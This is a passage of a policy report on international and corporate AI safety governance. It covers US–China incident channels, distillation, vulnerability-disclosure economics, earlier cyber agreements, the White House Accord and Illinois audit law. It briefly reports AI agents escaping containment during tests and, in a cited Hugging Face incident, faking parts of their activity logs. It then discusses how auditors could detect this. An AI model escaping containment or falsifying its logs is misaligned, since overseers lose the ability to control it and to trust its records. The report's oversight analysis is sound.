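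Having one official in charge of both could make a wider bargain easier. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But if China can get chips by promising incident reports, it has a reason to withhold reports when it wants more chips. It seems better to keep the two subjects separate, as the negotiators did in September.

That separation may not survive a crisis. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. An incident channel would be more durable if both governments promised in writing to keep it open during other disputes and assigned it to technical staff who stay in their posts when diplomats stop meeting.

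The US accusation that Chinese firms copy American models is harder to keep out of the talks. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers from a strong "teacher" model. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

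American officials consider some distillation of AI models theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, and US authorities made a similar accusation publicly in September. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

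China has a point, since distillation is legal and common elsewhere and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. But the American worry goes beyond lost sales. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that these researchers have used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for this purpose. Mehta lists distillation among the issues that block cooperation.

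The dispute affects what rivals can be expected to exchange under a testing standard, because a complete record of a model solving a difficult task can also be used to train another model. If American evaluators ran the 41 public cyber tasks from the Kimi K3 test ten times each and sent Beijing every transcript, China would get 410 training examples. That is less than a tenth of the 5,000 answers the Shanghai researchers started with, but each could show in detail how a leading model breaks into software. The two countries could compare their testing methods just as well by exchanging scores, computing budgets and numbers of attempts, but neither could then inspect the other's raw evidence.

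### Who leads, and what counts as safe

The United States wants to lead and rejects global control, while China has founded its own organisation in Shanghai. Other states suspect that whoever leads will write rules that protect its own companies. Pakistan, a founding member of China's organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads the remark as a criticism of US chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones.

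Rivals can avoid part of this dispute by choosing arrangements that need no leader, such as a channel between two capitals. A technical committee in which both countries already take part, such as the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, can manage an incident form. The form could state that "AI" and "SI" mean the same thing, so that each president could keep using their own term. These arrangements would not settle who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the two governments are unlikely to accept each other's judgement on that soon.

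China and the United States mean different things by AI safety. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party can count as unsafe. An American evaluator would not score that as a failure. If a common standard covered "harmful content" without defining it, each side could use the standard to justify rules the other rejects.

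There is more agreement on practical dangers. In November 2026 the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report with Chinese and British co-leads. In it, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) and their colleagues consider the most pressing risks to be crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems. They think catastrophic risks deserve preparation even though scientists poorly understand what might trigger them. Their definition of an AI incident lists much the same harms as the OECD's, including violations of rights.

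The shared wording on rights would probably fail in practice, because China and the EU disagree about which rights people have. Harms such as power cuts and stolen files are easier to agree on. Contributors to the report include Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, but it does not represent any institution's or country's position. The report also leaves out military AI, the subject on which Bessent reported the firmest agreement.

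### When to give up a secret flaw

States fear that sharing a warning will reveal their sources and methods. If the United States told China that criminals had broken into a Chinese power company, China would want to know how the United States could see inside the company's network. Often the sender can limit the warning to details that a private security firm could also have found, and wait until such a firm has published something similar.

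An unpatched flaw is a harder case because disclosure destroys its value for spying. Suppose a state gains V by keeping a flaw secret but loses L if a rival finds the flaw and uses it first, which happens with probability p. The expected loss from secrecy is p × L, so the state should report the flaw to the software's maker when p × L exceeds V. If V is 10 and L is 40, the state should report the flaw when p is above 0.25 and keep it secret when p is below 0.25.

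Two well-known estimates of how often somebody else finds the same flaw date from 2017, long before current AI models. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organisation, studied a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software and put the yearly rate between 15% and 20%.

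| Estimate of p over one year | Expected loss when L is 40 | Choice when V is 10 | Rise in p needed to favour disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 2.3 | Keep | 4.4 times |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 6 | Keep | 1.7 times |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 8 | Keep | 1.25 times |

At these rates, the state keeps the flaw for the first year. Neither estimate exactly matches p in the formula. The true value would be lower if some finders are friendly researchers who report the flaw, and higher if a rival's spies find flaws and tell nobody, since those flaws never enter the data.

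AI search may raise p because more people can look for flaws and many of them use similar models. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw within a year. The chance that at least one finds it is about 14%. If AI doubles each rival's chance to 10%, that figure rises to about 27%, and disclosure becomes the better choice. In practice the searches would not be independent, since two agencies that run the same model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. This overlap lowers the chance that at least one rival finds a given flaw, but it raises the chance that a rival finds a flaw the state itself discovered using the same model.

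If open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models, a flaw that only the best closed model can find today may be one that anyone with a downloaded model can find by next summer. A state that found such a flaw could reasonably plan to disclose it within a few months.

However, if important software contains thousands of undiscovered flaws, better tools may lead each searcher to different ones, and the chance of two searchers finding the same flaw could stay low. A clearing house such as Gold Eagle could help settle this by publishing how many of the flaws it receives have already been reported by someone else. If flaws were plentiful, a spy agency would also lose less by disclosing one, because it could replace it.

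The formula leaves out several things that affect the decision, including theft. The US National Security Agency had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, according to the *Washington Post* in 2017. In April of that year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's stolen exploit for the flaw. In May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, which locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but disclosing a flaw does not protect people who fail to install the patch. If a patch would prevent only 60% of the loss, the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.42.

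The formula also includes only the losses that the state cares about. If the same flaw would cause foreigners another 40 in losses, and the state counted those too, the threshold would fall to 0.125 and disclosure would be the better choice even at the 15% estimate. An international agreement could therefore change the decision, with the same technology, by giving each state a reason to count damage abroad. Each state would be more willing to disclose if it expected the others to do the same.

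Finally, the agency that gains V is usually not the ministry that bears L. Since 2017 the United States has had a published process in which several departments review such flaws together, and Britain described a similar one in 2018. Other governments could copy this without revealing any flaws. They could also publish how many flaws they reviewed and what share they disclosed, although outsiders could not easily check the figures.

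### What happened to earlier cyber agreements

The closest precedent for the current talks is an agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage against governments. The two governments also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline.

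In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By then the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. In the weeks before the summit, US officials also made it known that they were preparing sanctions. The agreement may have helped, but FireEye's figures can't separate its effect from the effects of these other events.

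The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was clearly going beyond the agreement. The next month the United States charged two men with stealing data for China's Ministry of State Security from more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. China denied the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and their cyber dialogue had lapsed after a meeting in October 2017.

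The promise was also difficult to check because it depended on the reason for a theft. If spies copied an aircraft design, investigators would have to show that they meant it for a company and not for the air force. An AI agreement that depended on whether an incident was "malicious" would have the same weakness. A duty to report any agent that enters a foreign computer without permission would avoid this problem, because investigators could use the victim's logs to check whether it had happened.

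In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on UN norms under which states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all states to follow the experts' report. On the same day hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, which Russia denied carrying out. The norms are voluntary, so breaking them carried no penalty.

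The norms may still have had some effect, because nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. The norms also gave victims agreed terms for accusing an attacker. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) reviews two decades of cyber diplomacy and lists weak enforcement and slow multilateral results among the main problems, and practical cooperation in smaller, targeted formats among the achievements. Rice and Lindsey Curtet wrote before Mythos and expected AI to change the speed and number of attacks more than their nature.

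One such format worked briefly between Russia and the United States, which trusted each other very little. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, a gang that locked victims' computers for ransom, and said it was acting on a US request. The cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. A shared criminal enemy can evidently bring rivals together, but an exchange has to produce something useful quickly because it may not last.

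### What the other states want

The European Union wants access to frontier models without needing Washington's permission, and it wants to keep its AI Act. It can make progress while the United States and China argue, because American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU must follow the same law. The Commission could ask both to report incidents on the same form. If that form followed the OECD's questions, companies would be using a common format before their governments had agreed on one. The EU is less likely to accept a global standard weaker than its own rules.

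Britain already coordinates the network of institutes and would like a larger role in setting the agenda. It will have a chance in 2027, when it chairs the G20. The group is small enough to be manageable and includes most of the necessary parties, among them the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union. The G20 works by consensus, which rules out anything ambitious. But Britain could seek a declaration, as short as the one that launched FATF, in which every member agrees to name an office to receive AI incident warnings.

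India puts access and development first. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. India also has a practical interest in threat warnings after the break-ins by AI agents that its cybersecurity agency disclosed in October. It usually avoids joining either great power's bloc, so it would probably support a technical exchange more readily than a coalition that asked it to restrict trade with China.

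African states have joined different groups. Ten helped found China's organisation, while Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy emphasises skills, data and computing infrastructure, and many governments will judge a safety agreement by whether it brings any of these. African states have 54 votes in the General Assembly, more than a quarter of the total, but few specialists who could act on an alert at night. The shortage extends beyond Africa. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

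These aims allow a modest exchange. Europe and Britain would supply much of the testing method, and India and the African states would want training and early notice in return. An agreement that offered poorer states only new reporting duties would probably lose them to a rival that offered courses and computers.

### What rivals could share at least cost

The table ranks the main candidates by how much a state gives up when it shares them with a rival.

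| Item | Cost to the sender | Use to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Names of duty officers, with regular test calls | Almost none | Knows whom to call |
| Rules for running tests and reporting uncertainty | Very low, since much is already public | Can compare results |
| Lessons from containment failures | Low once the developer has fixed the fault | Can avoid the same escape |
| Notice that an agent has entered foreign systems | Embarrassment, and a hint about the model's abilities | Can stop the damage and avoid blaming a government |
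| Unpatched flaws | High while p is below the threshold | High |
| Full transcripts and secret test tasks | High, because they can help train or prepare a rival model | Moderate |

A state can benefit from sharing lessons about containing AI agents with its rivals. An American company gains little from keeping Chinese developers ignorant of how agents escape, because an agent that escapes in China can reach American computers. A nuclear precedent dates from 1962, when a US defence official, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. The main objection to sharing them is that a developer with better containment may feel free to test more dangerous models.

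Testing rules are also a promising place to start because Bessent has already offered to discuss them. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Both sides could propose changes to the guidance published by the network of institutes without having to hand over a model.

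Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council a ban on AI-made biological weapons. He would create a global alert system only after that ban was in place and governments had ways to verify each other's commitments. Rival states could accept the ban with little political difficulty, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids such weapons. Verification is the hardest of these steps, but alerts don't have to wait for it, because the recipient of an alert can check its own network. It can't, however, know about incidents that the sender didn't report.

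The United States and China have in effect begun with the alerts, and they could easily test whether the channel works. Each side could send one unannounced practice message a month, written as if an AI agent had entered a named network, and record how long the other took to pass it to an engineer who could act on it.

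## Getting companies to join and checking what they do

The United States and China can test a hotline without companies' help, but most of what they would report over it is in AI developers' records, which few laws require developers to hand over. Most of the 2026 proposals therefore depend on companies seeing some benefit in joining, and on someone being able to check whether they keep their promises.

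### What companies gain and what they risk

A developer that sells in many places would rather pass one set of tests than a different set in each place. When California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they could add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). To limit this problem, Illinois and California let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the federal rule must also require independent audits.

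Standards can also give companies legal protection. Under one of the California laws, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm its AI causes, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This protection matters more to developers now that California has sued OpenAI, but it could also lead a company to look for the easiest audit that qualifies.

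Another reason for a careful developer to want common rules is that careless rivals can hurt it. Suppose two developers would each have to spend $100 million, mostly in delayed sales, to test a new model properly. Each developer's testing would prevent $150 million in expected losses, split equally between the two, from an accident that would scare away both companies' customers. A developer that tested alone would spend $100 million to save $75 million, but if both tested, each would spend $100 million to save $150 million. Both would therefore accept a common rule, but only if each could check that the other was obeying it.

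Aalok Mehta, who worked on AI policy at Google before joining the Center for Strategic and International Studies, considers customers' trust the companies' biggest incentive, according to WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* cites a September survey in which three-quarters of Americans said AI firms had not done enough to prevent major damage. But a developer that reports a failure may lose customers to one that never looked for failures, unless both have to report.

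Joining also carries legal and commercial risks. Testers may see trade secrets, and a review can delay a release. The US government's voluntary pre-release testing scheme is meant to reduce both risks. Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies can submit a model up to 30 days early and get protection for their intellectual property. A public promise can also create liability, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat breaking it as a deceptive trade practice. Mehta sees this as the main way to enforce voluntary commitments, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

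Developers of closed models have the most trade secrets to protect. They can also demonstrate the most, since they keep records of what their models do for customers and can correct a fault in every copy at once. Developers of open-weight models cannot record what downloaded copies do or correct faults in them, so a standard that required either would exclude these developers. They may also earn too little from free models to pay for yearly audits. However, anyone can already check the models' abilities, so common tests would reveal few trade secrets.

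Security firms would gain customers from any rule that requires outside testing. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked auditing protocols seventh in importance among AI security priorities. The researchers disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells audits and security tests to AI labs and could profit from their advice. Security firms may be less eager to join a free exchange of threat intelligence, because many of them sell it.

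### What became of the 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

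The average company satisfied 53% of the items. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.)

Four of the items concern sharing information.

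| Item | Companies that satisfied it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 |

Every company earned the first point by belonging to a consortium the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members used the consortium to give the government non-public information. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the last point by agreeing to let the institute test their models. Even these two scores therefore reflect access to models, not warnings anyone sent.

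A low score may mean that a company acted but didn't disclose it, which is especially likely for security measures. Some high scores also mean little, since many of the fourteen companies with full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images got them because they made no models that produce either. The study measures what an outsider could confirm, and members of a threat exchange would have the same difficulty confirming that others were contributing. Wang and colleagues recommend making promises precise, fitting them to each kind of company, and having companies report publicly on what they did, for example after six months.

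Reporting to governments has probably changed most since 2024, largely because of new state incident-reporting laws. Illinois also asks large developers for a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. Companies have also disclosed more about their failures, and Meta has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

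It is harder to tell whether companies now warn each other more, because members of the Frontier Model Forum publish little about what they share. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, says in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) that the Biden administration knew at the time that pledges would not be enough. The administration followed the pledges with an executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

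### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

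Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt these layers. The one thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that such meetings may raise competition-law concerns. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, no federal agency supervises compliance and there are no penalties.

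The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

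Each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it has standards to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, in which audits depend on earlier steps that the proposal does not spell out. The White House also calls the standards "minimum internal standards", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum.

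Still, the dates make the promises easier to enforce. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise worded with "should", but it can easily check whether the company hired an auditor by 31 December. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates, so the official who would punish companies for breaking the promises has helped to shape them. The FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over disclosure and containment, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece critical of the companies.

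The Accord leaves auditing almost entirely undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who may audit, what independence means and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls, test a narrow part of them and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these questions open. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* adds that the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or specify how to measure them.

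The Accord is narrower on threat intelligence than the eight commitments of 2023. One of those was to share information about risks with governments and other companies, but none of the Accord's four layers involves warning anyone outside the company.

### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois will be the first US state to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) sets out who has to comply and what happens if they don't.

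| | White House Accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six signatories | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Timing | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for results | Every year from 2028 |
| Independence | Undefined | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Auditor's access | Undefined | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions |
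| Who gets the report | A committee of the company's board | The public and the state, with redactions, within 30 days |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million at first, then up to $3 million |

The Illinois law is much more specific, but it also has weaknesses. A $1 million fine is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered. The auditor mostly checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The developer chooses the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, so a developer with lax thresholds could get a clean report. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the whole law, but the text limits it to the section on frameworks and related disclosures. This leaves out the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is in another section.

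The state may also learn less than the auditor does. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, as far as they can without revealing the redacted information. Congressman Ro Khanna wants auditors under the Accord to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, which would avoid this problem.

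### What an auditor has to see

Suppose a developer says that its agents cannot reach the internet during tests. To check this, an auditor would need the network settings, the records of past tests and the right to choose which records to read. Choosing at random is not enough when failures are rare. If agents escaped in 20 of 10,000 tests in a year, an auditor who read 100 random records would have about an 18% chance of finding an escape. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 1,400. Searching all the records with software and then reading the suspicious ones closely would be better.

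The auditor also needs records that the agents could not have changed. In the Hugging Face incident, agents faked parts of their activity logs, so an auditor should compare those logs with records from separate network equipment. The auditor should choose which period to examine, since METR and Redwood had access to only part of the incident.

A yearly audit may find a problem long after it has caused damage. Evaluators who work inside the company could report it sooner. Dario Amodei has called for permanent evaluators of this kind, and Sam Altman has committed OpenAI to accepting them. An executive order from California's governor also contemplates placing state-approved auditors at frontier companies. But evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may become too friendly with them, so companies would need to rotate the evaluators.

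To protect its secrets, a developer in Illinois can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. California will require registered auditors to keep their supporting documents for at least ten years. One audit could therefore serve both states only if the developer allowed the auditor to keep the evidence. The two parties could store it in a sealed archive at the developer's office, and the auditor could take a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Years later, the auditor could prove that the evidence was unchanged without having taken any secrets out of the building.

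Who chooses and pays the auditor can matter as much as what the auditor sees. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

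The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one helped. An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke. But the old system in Gujarat resembles the one planned for AI, since developers will choose and pay their auditors under both the Accord and the Illinois law. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also argues for rules, because careless auditors can otherwise undercut careful ones.

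Illinois could fix this fairly easily. It can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. If it charged them for the audits as well, it could assign the auditors itself.

### Foreign developers and downloaded models

An auditor with no legal power over a developer can still test its models. The table shows what outsiders could confirm in three situations.

| Question | Developer that admits auditors | Foreign developer that refuses, model online only | Downloaded model |
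|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do for an ordinary user? | Yes | Yes, by paying for access | Yes |
| What can it do without safeguards? | Yes | Only by getting past them | Usually, by removing them |
| Is it the version that testers examined? | Yes | No | Yes, by comparing digital fingerprints |
| Did it escape during the developer's own tests? | Yes, if the records are complete | No | No |
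| Who is misusing it? | Partly, from customer records | No | No |

A downloaded model is in some ways the easiest to check, because laboratories in Nairobi and London can run the same file and know that neither has received a special version. But anyone can retrain a copy, which then has a different fingerprint and may have different abilities, so the test result applies only to the original. The file also contains no proof of how much computing power its maker used, which determines whether the Illinois law applies.

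When a foreign developer offers its model only online, outsiders can learn about the product but hardly anything about the company. A government could require more information before it buys, for example by letting its ministries use only models whose developers accept an audit. An exchange that cannot get an audit should say so next to the developer's test results, so that members don't mistake a good score for evidence of good conduct.

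### Do the leading companies write rules to suit themselves?

AI Central argues that the Accord favors the large labs because its four layers match what they already have. The Accord says it may later make sense to turn these layers into law. Smaller and open-weight developers would then have to build all four from nothing, under rules their competitors wrote. The usual reply is that only the developers know enough to write the rules. National Law Review points out that they have technical knowledge regulators may lack, and that detailed rules from outsiders could quickly become obsolete.

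So far the evidence that large AI companies support safety rules to hold back smaller competitors is mixed. OpenAI supported the California laws that the software trade association opposed, which fits the charge. But the association said it objected to separate state standards, which would cause problems for companies of any size. The Accord also does little to hold back competitors, since it isn't binding, and AI Central itself says that the signatories had publicly demanded more. A binding law could do more. If complying cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.05%. The Illinois threshold at least exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

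Developers' knowledge makes them well placed to propose tests and supply evidence, but the public bears much of the risk, so the case for letting developers decide what counts as a pass is much weaker. Older standards bodies have faced the same problem, and their experience suggests which safeguards are worth copying.

Balanced membership helps only if it extends to the final vote. The American National Standards Institute's rules normally prevent any single interest group from holding more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. In 1980 an expert panel at the US National Fire Protection Association approved a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the US Supreme Court refused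 to exempt this conduct from competition law.

Publishing draft standards for criticism works well when somebody has to answer it. Between 1997 and 2000, NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to attack 15 candidates for a new encryption standard, and chose one by two Belgians that is still used almost everywhere. In 2006 it approved a random number generator that the US National Security Agency had promoted. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever designed it could have built in a secret way to break it. NIST dropped it only in 2014, after leaked documents had greatly strengthened the suspicion that this had happened.

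Independent funding has a promising record in accounting. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board used to rely partly on contributions from companies and accounting firms. In 1994 it abandoned a plan to make companies count employees' stock options as a cost, after companies lobbied hard and the Senate voted against it. In 2002 Congress began funding the board through a compulsory fee on listed companies, and two years later the board adopted the rule. The Enron scandal had also changed the politics by then, so the new funding was probably only part of the reason.

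An AI standards body could charge developers a similar fee in proportion to their revenue, so that none could threaten to stop paying. The six signatories of the Accord could adopt the other two safeguards without waiting for a law, by publishing the drafts from their regular meetings and giving outsiders most of the votes.
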